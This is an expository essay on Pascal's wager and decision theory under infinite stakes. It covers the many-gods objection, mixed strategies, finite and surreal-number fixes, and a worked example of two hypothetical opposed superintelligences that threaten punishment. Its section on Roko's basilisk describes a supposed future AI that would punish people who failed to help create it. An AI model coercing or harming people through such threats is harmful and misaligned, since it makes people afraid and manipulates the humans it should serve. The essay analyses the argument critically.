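# Choosing among hypothetical superintelligences that make opposed threats and promises

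## What is the choice, and where does the problem come from?

Pascal's wager is an argument for committing oneself to God based on what a person stands to gain rather than on evidence that God exists. The French mathematician and philosopher Blaise Pascal made it in notes published after his death as the *Pensées* (1670). In its best-known form, those who commit themselves to God gain an infinite reward if he exists, so even a very small chance that he exists is reason enough to commit. The same reasoning applies to any being that could attach an enormous reward or punishment to a choice. Since 2010, a related argument has circulated among people who think about superintelligent machines, which are hypothetical artificial agents far more capable than any human.

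The problem arises with two such beings that want opposite things. One would punish anyone who refuses to do a certain thing, and the other would punish anyone who does it. Someone who gives each of them even a slight chance of existing risks punishment either way. The question is what the reasoning behind the wager still recommends to that person, if anything.

### Expected utility

The choice is a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain. A decision problem consists of acts, states and outcomes. Acts are the options open to the person. States are the ways the world might be that affect the result and are outside the person's control. An outcome is what an act leads to in a given state. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how much the person values it, and each state has a credence, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the person believes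 it is the actual one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* introduces the method with a small bet. The player pays a dollar to bet on a fair coin toss and receives three dollars on heads and nothing on tails. The net result is a gain of two dollars or a loss of one. The example assumes that the player values each dollar at face value.

| | Heads (credence 1/2) | Tails (credence 1/2) |
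|---|---|---|
| Play | 2 | −1 |
| Do not play | 0 | 0 |

The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by the credence in the corresponding state. Playing has an expected utility of (2 × 1/2) + (−1 × 1/2) = 1/2, and not playing has an expected utility of 0. According to expected utility theory, a rational person performs the act with the highest expected utility, so this person should play. If the prize drops from three dollars to two, the expected utility of playing falls to (1 × 1/2) + (−1 × 1/2) = 0, so the two acts tie and the theory permits either.

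Whether to play depends on the player's credences as well as the prize. In the example with the three-dollar prize, the player might suspect that the coin favours tails. If their credence in heads is h, the expected gain from playing is 2h − (1 − h), or 3h − 1, dollars, which is above zero only when h is above one third. Every finite prize offered at a finite price has a break-even credence like this, and a person whose credence is below it should not play.

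Decision theorists often read the probabilities in the sum as degrees of belief, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains, though others read them as objective chances or as the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants. The first reading suits this subject because nobody can observe how often gods or superintelligences appear. For most contemporary theorists, utility measures preference. It need not be money or pleasure, or be selfish. For example, a parent may attach more utility to a child's survival than to their own.

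The sizes of the utilities matter too, not only their order. The same entry describes a person deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk, with a credence of 0.6 in rain. Suppose being dry without the umbrella is worth 10, being dry but carrying it 5, and getting wet 0. Taking the umbrella is then worth 5, and leaving it at home is worth (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 10) = 4. If the three outcomes are instead worth 8, 4 and 2, their order is the same, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it 4.4, so leaving it is now better. The choice of zero point and unit doesn't matter, because adding the same amount to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the ranking of the acts.

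### The canonical wager

Pascal's text contains several arguments that are not clearly separated. In the first, a person loses nothing by wagering for God: "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing." If that were so, credences would hardly matter, because the wager could not leave a person worse off. Pascal immediately imagines an opponent who replies that he may be wagering too much. A religious life does require giving up something, at least a worldly life.

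His second argument answers this with a calculation. It assumes that the chance that God exists is one half and that the stake is one life. A gambler would be foolish to decline three lives for one at even odds, and here the prize is an eternity of happy life. Pascal's third argument drops the assumption of one half, because with an infinite prize any chance above zero is enough. Philosophers usually mean this third argument by "Pascal's wager", and this report will call it the canonical wager.

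| | God exists (credence p) | God does not exist (credence 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

The letters f₁, f₂ and f₃ stand for finite utilities, whose exact values don't matter. On the usual reading, wagering for God means taking up a way of life and keeping to it. Pascal knew that people cannot believe at will, and he advised unbelievers to act like believers, going to mass and taking holy water, until belief followed.

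Calculating with ∞ requires two rules. Adding a finite number to infinity leaves infinity, and so does multiplying infinity by a positive number. The expected utilities are then:

- wagering for God: (p × ∞) + ((1 − p) × f₁) = ∞
- wagering against God: (p × f₂) + ((1 − p) × f₃), a finite number

The first line is larger for every p above zero. Even if p is one in a billion and a religious life reduces utility by a million units, only the first line comes to infinity. Unlike the coin bet, which had a break-even credence of one third, this bet has none. Infinity overwhelms everything finite in the sum, which the philosophers Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, call the swamping effect of infinity.

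Only a credence of exactly zero avoids this conclusion, on the convention that zero times infinity is zero. The comparison is then between f₁ and f₃, the two lives in a world without God, and the believer's may well be the worse one. The argument therefore needs three premises: the table is right, rationality requires a positive credence in God, and rationality requires maximising expected utility. Each has its critics. A strict atheist may insist on a credence of zero, for instance because the concept of God seems to contain a contradiction. People often defend maximising expected utility by pointing to averages over many trials, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* observes that this defence gives little support to a choice made only once.

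The infinite entry in the table causes a more technical difficulty. Standard versions of expected utility theory include a continuity axiom. Roughly, if someone prefers a first thing to a second and the second to a third, then some gamble between the first and the third must be exactly as good to them as getting the second for certain. If the first thing is salvation, the second is one dollar and the third is nothing, no gamble meets this condition. Hájek and Jackson picture a dial that controls the chance of salvation. The gamble is better than the dollar at every setting above zero and worse at zero. So a defender of the canonical wager has to give up the axiom, and with it the usual foundation of expected utility theory, which the third premise relies on.

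That is a real drawback, but much of the wager's argument works without an infinite reward. Hájek and Jackson point out that the argument is addressed to a finite number of people. One of those with a positive credence in God must have the smallest, and a finite reward large enough for that person is large enough for the others. Suppose that wagering means giving up c in every state and brings a reward R if God exists, while not wagering is worth 0. For someone with credence p in God, wagering is then worth pR − c, which is better than not wagering whenever R is greater than c divided by p. If p is one in a billion and c is a million, as above, R has to exceed 10¹⁵, which is enormous but finite. Vast finite stakes at tiny probabilities raise their own puzzles, which philosophers discuss as Pascal's mugging.

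A threat can replace the promise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* sets out a table in which unbelievers receive infinite punishment if God exists. Any positive credence in God then makes the expected utility of unbelief minus infinity. Hájek and Jackson doubt that Pascal meant this, since he wrote that God's justice to the outcast is less vast than his mercy to the elect. The version with a threat is still closer to what happened on an internet forum in 2010. Neither version includes a second god with different wishes. Denis Diderot noticed this omission in 1746, when he remarked that an imam could reason the same way.

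### Roko's basilisk

LessWrong is a community blog, founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, where users discuss rationality, decision theory and artificial intelligence. In July 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument there that people later named Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. On the forum, a "basilisk" is information that harms those who learn it, a sense that goes back to a 1988 science fiction story by David Langford. The fullest account of the affair is *Roko's basilisk*, a wiki page on the Alignment Forum, which belongs to the same community.

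Roko imagined a superintelligence with good aims. Yudkowsky had proposed that a safe machine might act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer, an idea he called coherent extrapolated volition. Roko reasoned that such a machine would want to exist as early as possible, because every year of delay would mean more deaths and perhaps a risk of human extinction. It might therefore have committed itself in advance to punishing people who knew of the danger of extinction but did not give all their disposable income to reducing it. The prospect of punishment would lead present-day people to give more. The most likely targets would be those who had followed the argument. People who had never thought about the matter would be safe, because a threat cannot influence someone who does not know about it.

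Oddly, the punishment comes after the behaviour it is supposed to change. Here Roko drew on Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, in which an agent takes into account that other agents may be predicting its reasoning. The wiki page illustrates this with Alice, who lives now, and Bob, a program that will run later. Bob's code makes him do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. If Alice knows the code exactly and is certain that Bob will one day run, she already has a reason to pay. This does not show that a real machine would have any reason to carry out such a threat once it existed, and most critics have attacked the argument at that point.

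Roko concluded that nobody should build a machine that reasons this way, since a machine meant to serve human values would end up torturing people. Outsiders later misread him as recruiting for Yudkowsky's programme, and many retellings still present his argument as a choice between helping to build the machine and risking its punishment. Unlike Roko's own argument, this misreading has the structure of Pascal's wager.

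Yudkowsky replied angrily in the comments, deleted the post and its discussion, and banned the topic from the site for several years. The ban drew more attention to the argument. A few months later an anonymous editor added the story to an article about LessWrong, taking the deletion as proof that the forum's members believed the argument. The website RationalWiki eventually gave the argument a separate article, and in 2014 the magazine *Slate* called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time. Yudkowsky wrote that year that he had never thought Roko was right. He had worried that some unknown variant of the idea might do harm, and he saw no benefit to anyone in spreading it.

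The idea distressed some people, including one person at Yudkowsky's research institute who, according to Roko, had terrible nightmares about it. But belief in the argument seems to have been rare. Commenters on the original post rejected it, and a user named Gwern later wrote that "only a few LWers seem to take the basilisk very seriously". This evidence comes from the community that the outside reports had mocked, and no one appears to have counted the believers. However, according to the Alignment Forum page, those reports offered no evidence of widespread belief beyond the deletion and the ban, though the ban also made good information hard to collect.

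### Two opposed superintelligences

Some writers have used Pascal's table for choices about machines that threaten nobody. *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (Leben, 2020) applies it to the choice of whether to build advanced AI at all. With opposed agents, the threats are central to the choice. A small example, invented for this purpose rather than taken from the literature, allows a comparison of what different theories recommend.

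Agent A is a possible future superintelligence that would punish everyone who does not help build it. Agent B is another, which would punish everyone who does help build A. At most one of them will ever exist. A person who has heard of both can choose whether to help build A. An ordinary life, without helping or being punished, has value 0. Helping lowers that value by c, for the money and time taken from ordinary life, and either punishment lowers it by H, which is far larger. The person has credence p that A will exist, q that B will, and 1 − p − q that neither will.

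| | A exists (credence p) | B exists (credence q) | Neither exists (credence 1 − p − q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help to build A | −c | −H − c | −c |
| Do not help | −H | 0 | 0 |

If A exists, the helper loses only c, while the person who did not help suffers H. If B exists, the helper loses c and also suffers H, while the other person loses nothing. If neither exists, the helper loses c for no benefit. Where figures are useful, let c be 1 and H be 1,000,000. The top row is then −1, −1,000,001 and −1, and the bottom row is −1,000,000, 0 and 0.

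The table assumes that each agent would do what it threatens, and that p and q don't depend on what the person does. The second assumption is a simplification, because helping to build A presumably makes A a little more likely. It treats one person's contribution as too small to matter, so someone who could build A alone would need a different table.

The threats here also represent promises. Suppose that A rewarded its helpers with H and left everyone else alone. The entries in the first column would then be H − c and 0 instead of −c and −H. Both are higher by H, so the gap between the two acts stays the same, and for a finite H the comparison of expected utilities does not change. If H is infinite, promises can't be swapped for threats in this way, because calculating the gap would require subtracting one infinity from another, which is undefined.

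## Why do opposed infinite threats give no answer?

In a one-line remark, Diderot quotes Pascal as saying that people risk nothing by believing a false religion and everything by disbelieving a true one, and answers that an imam can say just as much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates the line to 1746, when Diderot published his *Pensées philosophiques*, but it comes from a bolder sequel that he kept to himself. An incomplete copy of the sequel appeared in Holland in 1770. The 1746 book does contain the general principle that reasoning which proves the case for both sides proves it for neither. Diderot applied it there to martyrs, since true religion and fanaticism both have them.

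Philosophers call this the many-gods objection, which is that Pascal's wager leaves out other possible gods, some of whom reward or punish the opposite behaviour. In Diderot's version, a Muslim can use Pascal's argument word for word. This is a problem for Pascal but does little to help an atheist, because it doesn't introduce a god who rewards atheism.

Later writers supplied a sceptic-favouring god, who rewards non-believers and withholds the reward from believers. Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, reports that the philosopher Jeff Jordan found the earliest use of such a god against the wager in an essay on Pascal by the critic Leslie Stephen, in his *Studies of a Biographer* (1898). David Hume had a similar thought more than a century earlier, though he wasn't discussing the wager. He wrote that if a god did take offence at human folly, only philosophical sceptics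 would deserve the god's indulgence, because they try to suspend judgement on matters far beyond them.

In 1966 James Cargile showed how easily anyone can invent more gods. For each real number, there could be a god who prefers contemplating that number to any other activity. This gives infinitely many possible gods, none of whom needs scripture or followers. J. L. Mackie (1982) returned to actual religions and pointed out that Christianity isn't the only option. If only one church can save people, it might be that of the Anabaptists, the Mormons, or the worshippers of Kali or Odin rather than the Church of Rome.

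Michael Martin (1983) added a "perverse master", who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't. Unlike Diderot's rival god, who wants a different religion, Martin's punishes the act that Pascal recommends. Agent B in the example of the two superintelligences similarly punishes exactly what agent A demands.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes on Pascal's wager, an invented god causes trouble for the wager only if it meets two conditions. First, it must offer an infinite reward, since otherwise Pascal's God offers more. The notes exclude Kali and Odin from Mackie's list for this reason. Second, its demands must conflict with those of its rivals. If one of Cargile's gods saves everyone whose faith is otherwise adequate, it doesn't matter that nobody knows his favourite number.

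### Two gods, then three

Duncan puts the objection into tables. He starts with a god who saves only Christians and a god who saves only Muslims. Under either god, people who aren't saved cease to exist rather than being tormented, so every entry except salvation is a finite number, written f with a subscript.

| | Christian-favouring god exists | Muslim-favouring god exists | No god exists | Expected utility |
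|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose Christianity | ∞ | f₁ | f₂ | ∞ |
| Choose Islam | f₃ | ∞ | f₄ | ∞ |
| Choose non-theism | f₅ | f₆ | f₇ | finite |

As long as you give both gods a positive credence, both faiths have infinite expected utility, so expected utility can't rank one above the other. Diderot was right that Pascal's wager can't single out Christianity. But non-theism has only finite expected utility, so the wager is still an argument against it.

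A non-theist might add a generous god who saves everybody, which makes the expected utility of non-theism infinite too. Duncan thinks a defender of the wager can plausibly reply that non-theism still looks like the riskier bet, because the non-theist wins only if the generous god exists, whereas a Christian wins if either the generous god or the Christian-favouring god exists. To match the believers, the non-theist also needs a god who favours sceptics.

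| | Christian-favouring god exists | Muslim-favouring god exists | Sceptic-favouring god exists | No god exists | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose Christianity | ∞ | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ | ∞ |
| Choose Islam | f₄ | ∞ | f₅ | f₆ | ∞ |
| Choose non-theism | f₇ | f₈ | ∞ | f₉ | ∞ |

Now all three choices tie. The non-theist only has to give the sceptic-favouring god a probability above zero. They don't have to believe in it, which would make them a kind of theist. Suppose someone's credence is 0.3 in the Christian-favouring god, 0.1 in the Muslim-favouring god and one in a trillion in the sceptic-favouring god. Each row still contains infinity times a positive number, so it still comes to infinity.

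Duncan calls this the ambitious version of the objection because it is supposed to defeat the wager whenever the credence in a sceptic-favouring god is above zero. Pascal says that any positive credence in God is enough, and the objector says the same about the sceptic-favouring god. Duncan rejects this version because he thinks the gods' relative probabilities should matter, and several philosophers have proposed rules under which they would. But the canonical wager depends on the standard rules for calculating with infinity, which ignore those probabilities.

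### Picking a god anyway

Jordan offered a reply on behalf of religion that the Stanford Encyclopedia's notes call "ecumenical". It compares the person facing many gods to Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally good piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer one. The ass would do better to eat from either pile, and someone who can't decide among the gods should likewise choose one and hope. If that is right, the objection stops people from arguing for a particular religion but still leaves them a reason to have one.

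The reply is good against a person whose credences fit the two-god table, because both faiths there offer some chance of an infinite reward and non-theism offers none. The notes give two answers. The first is that infinite rewards need not come from gods. "Supreme pleasure machines" might give infinite utility to people whatever they believe, so non-believers would have a chance of it too. The second is Martin's perverse master, who rewards people for not wagering for him.

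The answer from pleasure machines seems weaker to me than the one from the perverse master, for the reason Duncan gives about the generous god. A machine that rewards everyone also rewards believers, and they keep the extra chance that their own god exists.

 The perverse master is harder to absorb, because his reward goes to people who have refused the choice that the ecumenical reply recommends.

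The reply does not apply to the example of the superintelligences. The person can either help to build A or not help, and not helping is already what B wants. There is no third option that is worse than both, as starving is worse for the ass than eating either pile of hay.

### The two superintelligences with infinite stakes

Suppose that A and B threaten infinite punishments, so that H is infinite and c is still 1.

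| | A exists (credence p) | B exists (credence q) | Neither exists (credence 1 − p − q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help to build A | −1 | −∞ | −1 |
| Do not help | −∞ | 0 | 0 |

If the person's credence in B were exactly zero, helping would be worth −1 and not helping −∞, and A's threat would succeed at any positive p. With a positive credence in both agents, the sums are:

- helping: (p × −1) + (q × −∞) + ((1 − p − q) × −1) = −∞
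- not helping: (p × −∞) + (q × 0) + ((1 − p − q) × 0) = −∞

The two acts have the same expected value, however unequal the credences. Let p be one half and q one in a trillion. With the finite stake of 1,000,000, helping would be worth −1.000001 and not helping −500,000, so helping would be clearly better. With infinite stakes, both are worth −∞. The loss from complying makes no difference either, since subtracting 1 or 1,000 from −∞ leaves −∞.

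Infinite threats produce a tie more easily than infinite promises do. In Duncan's two-god table, non-theism loses because the non-theist only misses out on a reward. Suppose instead that two rival superintelligences each inflict infinite punishment on everyone who doesn't help to build it, and that a person can help only one. Helping either leaves the person exposed to the other's punishment, and helping neither exposes them to both. All three acts are worth −∞, and this tie doesn't require an agent that favours people who refuse to help.

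When there are promises but no threats, the options tie at positive infinity. A handout for a 2011 Harvard philosophy course has a table with two acts, wagering for the Christian God and wagering against him. The Christian God rewards those who wager for him, while a "self-loathing" God gives eternal bliss to exactly those who don't believe in him. Both acts are therefore worth ∞.

Combining promises and threats creates a different problem. Suppose A gives an infinite reward to those who help A and an infinite punishment to those who don't, and B does the reverse.

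| | A exists (credence p) | B exists (credence q) | Neither exists (credence 1 − p − q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help to build A | ∞ | −∞ | −1 |
| Do not help | −∞ | ∞ | 0 |

Each row now requires adding ∞ to −∞, and that sum has no value. If ∞ − ∞ were zero, then (∞ + 1) − ∞ would also be zero, because ∞ + 1 is the same as ∞. But cancelling the infinities first would leave 1. The same contradiction arises with any nonzero finite number in place of 1. For this reason, *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, which sets out the rules of this arithmetic, leaves ∞ − ∞ undefined.

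The comparison fails if even one act has an undefined expected utility. Suppose that A only threatens those who don't help and B only promises a reward to the same people. Helping then has a utility of −1 whatever happens. Not helping carries a chance of −∞ and a chance of ∞, so its expected utility is undefined and can't be ranked against −1. The wager's third premise is that people should choose the act with the highest expected utility if there is one, and here there isn't.

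Cargile's gods also lead to an undefined value, but for a different reason. Someone who treats infinitely many gods alike can't give each the same positive credence, because even credences of one in a billion would add up to more than 1. They might instead give each god an infinitesimal credence, which is above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Under the rules in *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, infinity times an infinitesimal is undefined as well. The expected utility of wagering for any of these gods is then undefined, even if none of them makes threats.

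### Tossing a coin

Infinite utility causes a problem for Pascal's wager even when there is only one god. In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, Hájek (2003) develops an argument by Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff about a mixed strategy, which leaves the choice of act to a chance device. In their example, a person wagers for God if a fair coin lands heads and against God if it lands tails. The expected utility is half of infinity plus half of a finite amount, which is infinite, so tossing the coin is exactly as good as wagering for God outright.

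Wagering for God only if a die lands a certain way, or only if a lottery ticket wins, has the same infinite expected utility as letting a coin toss decide. Hájek even considers wagering for God only if a meteor tunnels through a mountain and comes out the other side. He then argues that every act is a gamble of this sort, because someone who ignores the wager and goes for a beer, or who worships the devil, might still end up wagering for God one day. If that chance is above zero, the act has infinite expected utility. Every act would then be as good as every other and practical reasoning would be useless, which Hájek takes as a refutation of using infinite utilities in this way.

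With threats, the same reasoning makes every act as bad as possible. Suppose A threatens an infinite punishment and B does not exist. Tossing a coin over whether to help is worth −∞, because it leaves a half chance of not helping. Resolving to help is also worth −∞ unless success is certain. Even a one-in-a-million chance that the person will give up or run out of money is enough, if A counts that as a refusal.

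Both this objection and the many-gods objection depend on the fact that infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity. That probability is a credence in some god in Duncan's tables, and the chance of ending up as a believer in the coin toss. Hájek points out that Pascal needs this insensitivity to probability for the wager to work on people with very small credences, but that it also ruins the argument. A rule that ranked infinite prospects by their probability would put wagering outright above tossing a coin, and would also rank bets on different gods.

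The problem remains even for someone who thinks infinite stakes are probably nonsense. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a person who gives only a tiny credence to Pascal's premises. That credence times infinity is still infinite, so all this person's acts tie as well. If they also give some credence to a source of infinite punishment, the sums become undefined.

Bradley Monton (2011) defended the wager against mixed strategies, such as tossing a coin and wagering for God if it lands heads. If it lands tails, he argued, the person is back where they started, with the same reason to toss it again. Repeated tosses will eventually produce heads with probability 1, and from then on the person wagers for God. Robertson (2012) replied that some sequences carry no such guarantee. Suppose the person rolls a 4-sided die, then a 9-sided one, then a 16-sided one and so on, wagering for God if a particular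 face comes up. The chance that it never does is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which approaches one half. Kenny Easwaran and Monton answered that an idealised person with a continuum of moments for rolling dice would still end up wagering for God, though they conceded that nobody could physically do it.

Even if Monton's defence works for one god, it doesn't extend to opposed gods. It assumes that a person who gets tails has only a finite prospect, and therefore a reason to try again. If the decision table also includes a god who favours sceptics, a person who gets tails and remains a non-believer already has an infinite prospect. Tossing a coin doesn't help with A and B either. If both threaten infinite punishment, tossing it has a value of −∞, as do helping and not helping. If they also make infinite promises, the value of tossing it is undefined.

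### Four meanings of "underdetermined"

A choice is underdetermined if a decision theory doesn't settle it. That can happen in four ways, which call for different remedies.

The acts may tie, in which case expected utility theory permits either, as it did for the coin bet with the two-dollar prize. A small bonus breaks an ordinary tie, so if playing paid one cent more, the person should play. But no finite bonus for helping would break the tie between A's and B's infinite punishments.

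An act may have an undefined value, as when A and B both make infinite promises and threats. Two acts with undefined values are not tied, because a tie requires equal values, so the theory doesn't permit either act on the ground that it is as good as the other. Comparing them would require changing the theory or representing the stakes differently.

The options may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Suppose A would torment the person, B would torment the person's children, and the person cannot find a common measure for the two harms. Making it slightly easier to help A would not settle the choice, although it would if the options were exactly equally good. Vague credences can have a similar effect, even when all the stakes are finite and easy to compare.

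Finally, the theory may give a definite answer that depends on credences nobody can estimate finely enough. With the earlier finite stake of 1,000,000 and cost of 1, helping is worth −1 − 1,000,000q and not helping is worth −1,000,000p, so helping is better only if p exceeds q by more than one in a million. If q is 0.001, the person should help when p is 0.001002 but not when p is 0.0010005. People's credences about hypothetical superintelligences aren't accurate to the sixth decimal place. Still, better evidence about A and B could in principle decide this case, whereas it could not break the tie between their infinite punishments unless it reduced one of the credences to zero.

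## Does it help if one agent is more likely than its opposite?

Duncan tests the idea that infinite prospects are equally good whatever their probabilities by offering a free ticket to one of two lotteries, SAFE BET or LONG SHOT. In both, someone draws a marble from an urn that holds a million, one white and the rest black. SAFE BET pays a million dollars only if the marble is black, and LONG SHOT pays the same only if it is white. Anyone would take SAFE BET, and would be even surer of it if the prize were a trillion units of happiness. But if the prize is infinite, both tickets have infinite expected utility, so expected utility theory treats them as equally good.

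Duncan thinks it absurd that probabilities should stop mattering when the prize becomes infinite. He adds that any method that explains why SAFE BET is better will surely make the probabilities of rival gods matter too. A non-theist could then not rely on a tiny credence in a god who favours sceptics, because that god would have to be more probable than the others. The parallel claim about the two superintelligences is that a person should help build A if A is more likely than B. Several methods favour SAFE BET, but not all of them support that claim.

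### Choosing the likelier infinity

George Schlesinger (1994) and Jeff Jordan (2006) each proposed adding to decision theory the rule that a person choosing among options with infinite expected utility should pick the one most likely to yield the infinite reward. Under this rule, the person should choose SAFE BET.

In *Pascal's wager revisited*, Jordan (1998) had already explained why the theory needs some such change. He used a point made by the philosopher Edward McClennen about the monotonicity axiom, which is part of a standard version of expected utility theory. Suppose two gambles have the same good outcome and the same bad outcome, and differ only in the chance of the good one. The axiom requires a person to prefer the gamble with the better chance. But if the good outcome has infinite utility, both gambles have infinite expected utility, and a person who ranks them by expected utility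 must be indifferent between them. So someone who believes in infinite utilities has to violate either the axiom or the instruction to maximise expected utility. Jordan advised defenders of the wager to give up infinite utility and argue from a finite reward.

Schlesinger and Jordan's rule is about rewards, but it has an obvious counterpart for threats, which is to choose the act least likely to bring infinite punishment. Someone who helps has a chance q of being punished, and someone who doesn't has a chance p, so this version favours helping if p is greater than q and not helping if q is greater.

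But the rule takes only infinite outcomes into account. *Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio 2020) describes three tosses of a fair coin, each of which yields infinite utility on heads. On tails, one yields nothing, one yields 10,000 and one takes away 10,000. The chance of infinite utility is one half in all three, so the rule ranks them equally, even though picking the toss with the loss would be silly. The same thing happens with A and B when p equals q. Helping and not helping are then equally likely to bring infinite punishment, so the rule ranks them equally even though helping also means giving up c.

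A second rule that broke the remaining ties by comparing the options' finite parts would deal with this, but not with agents who make both infinite threats and infinite promises. Chen and Rubio give the example of a coin that brings infinite utility on heads and infinite disutility on tails. A coin biased nine to one towards heads is clearly better than a fair one, which is clearly better than one biased nine to one towards tails. All three have undefined rather than infinite expected utilities, so a rule for options with infinite expected utility doesn't apply to them.

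### Making the stake finite

Duncan keeps the theory but replaces the infinite utility of salvation with a finite one. He thinks the intuition behind the wager is that salvation is so good that worldly goods are insignificant beside any chance of it. An infinite utility is one way to represent this, and an "arbitrarily large" finite number is another. He suggests 100 to the power of 100¹⁰⁰. Like Hájek and Jackson's finite reward, this number still outweighs worldly goods at very small credences, but it also makes probabilities matter again. With salvation as the prize, SAFE BET is worth 0.999999 times this number and LONG SHOT 0.000001 times it, so SAFE BET is nearly a million times better.

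One objection Duncan answers is that the chance of salvation might be as small as the reward is large. If the chance were 1 divided by the size of the reward, for example, the expected utility of salvation would be only 1. Duncan replies that whoever sets up the table should then pick a bigger number for the reward, since it is meant to be large enough to make worldly goods insignificant. If the probability is itself arbitrarily small, he is willing to call the expected utility indeterminate.

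Hájek raised the other objection in 2003, arguing that a finite reward turns God into a satisficer, someone who settles for good enough. God could always have offered more, which doesn't fit a perfect being. Religious sects could also compete by claiming ever larger rewards from their gods. Duncan replies that the number only represents the idea of an incomparable good and doesn't measure how good salvation is, so a sect gains nothing by naming a larger one.

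Hájek's point about perfection doesn't affect A and B, because nobody supposes that a punishing machine must be perfect. The bidding war is a more serious problem for them. Duncan can treat his number as only a representation because his gods all offer the same thing, salvation. But a machine's punishment would be some actual amount of suffering, and one machine might inflict more than another. As long as A and B threaten the same H, though, a large finite H does what Duncan wants.

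### Surreal numbers

Chen and Rubio keep the infinite stake but do the arithmetic with surreal numbers, which the mathematician John Conway introduced in the 1970s. These include all the ordinary numbers along with infinite and infinitesimal ones.

Conway built each number from two sets of earlier numbers, a left set and a right set, with everything in the left set smaller than everything in the right. The new number is the simplest one between them. If both sets are empty, the result is 0. With 0 on the left and nothing on the right, the result is 1, and the reverse gives −1. If the left set contains 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the right set is empty, the result is ω (omega), which is larger than every ordinary number. Keeping that left set and putting ω on the right gives ω − 1, which is also infinite. The infinitesimal 1/ω has 0 on its left and 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to its right.

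The usual rules of arithmetic hold for all these numbers. Half of ω is less than ω, ω + 1 is more than ω, and ω − ω is 0. The older arithmetic for the sizes of infinite sets doesn't work here because it has the same defects as the arithmetic of ∞.

With ω in place of ∞, the three coin tosses that give 0, 10,000 and −10,000 on tails are worth 0.5ω, 0.5ω + 5,000 and 0.5ω − 5,000, so the toss with the gain ranks first and the one with the loss ranks last. The tosses that combine an infinite reward with an infinite punishment also have values. The fair coin is worth 0.5ω − 0.5ω, or 0. The coin biased towards heads is worth 0.9ω − 0.1ω, or 0.8ω, and the coin biased towards tails is worth −0.8ω.

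Surreal numbers also help with the continuity axiom, which the canonical wager violates. Hájek and Jackson imagine a dial that controls the chance of salvation, where no setting is exactly as good as a certain dollar. But if salvation is worth ω and the dollar is worth 1, a 1/ω chance of salvation is worth exactly 1, so an infinitesimal setting matches the dollar. Chen and Rubio prove that a person whose preferences satisfy surreal versions of the standard axioms ranks options as if by their expected utility in surreal numbers. Their proof assumes finitely many options, and they confine the theory to problems with finitely many states, so it does not yet cover Cargile's infinitely many gods.

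In 2003, Hájek rejected surreal utilities as a reading of Pascal. If salvation is the greatest possible good, nothing could improve on it, whereas ω + 1 is greater than ω. Chen and Rubio accept that Pascal may have thought of salvation this way, but they doubt it is rational to value salvation plus an apple no more than salvation alone. They are also more interested in the decision problem than in Pascal's text. Hájek's objection matters for A and B only if the threatened punishment is the worst possible, so that losing c as well would not make it worse.

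### Zeus, Athena and Apollo

Chen and Rubio apply their theory to a person who takes three gods seriously. Zeus rewards his own followers and damns everyone else. Athena rewards everyone. Apollo rewards atheists and damns everyone else, including people who worship him. Every reward is worth ω and every damnation −ω. If there is no god, the person gets an ordinary life worth 100.

| | Zeus exists | Athena exists | Apollo exists | No god exists |
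|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worship Zeus | ω | ω | −ω | 100 |
| Worship Athena | −ω | ω | −ω | 100 |
| Worship Apollo | −ω | ω | −ω | 100 |
| Be an atheist | −ω | ω | ω | 100 |

With ordinary infinities, every row has an undefined value if the person gives all three gods some credence, because each row contains both an infinite reward and an infinite punishment. Chen and Rubio calculate the surreal values for two sets of credences.

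| | Zeus 0.5, Athena 0.3, Apollo 0.1, no god 0.1 | Zeus 0.1, Athena 0.2, Apollo 0.2, no god 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Worship Zeus | 0.7ω + 10 | 0.1ω + 50 |
| Worship Athena | −0.3ω + 10 | −0.1ω + 50 |
| Worship Apollo | −0.3ω + 10 | −0.1ω + 50 |
| Be an atheist | −0.1ω + 10 | 0.3ω + 50 |

The top left entry, for example, is 0.5ω + 0.3ω − 0.1ω + 0.1 × 100. Worshipping Zeus is best under the first set of credences, and atheism is best under the second.

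Chen and Rubio's description of the second set as favouring atheism is a little misleading. The credence of 0.5 that no god exists adds 50 to every row, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Athena treats everyone alike, so her 0.2 doesn't affect it either. Atheism wins because Apollo, at 0.2, is more probable than Zeus, at 0.1. If those two credences were swapped, worshipping Zeus would be worth 0.3ω + 50 and atheism 0.1ω + 50. Even someone fairly sure that there is no god should then worship Zeus. The ranking depends on the relative credences of gods who disagree about the acts in question.

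Chen and Rubio conclude from this that the wager is mathematically coherent but can't do what its supporters want. It appealed to them because any credence above zero was enough, which seemed to allow "an end run around the evidence". Once the decision table includes gods with opposite demands, the best act depends on how much credence each god gets, and credences should respond to evidence. Supporters therefore still have to argue about which gods are likely, however much is at stake.

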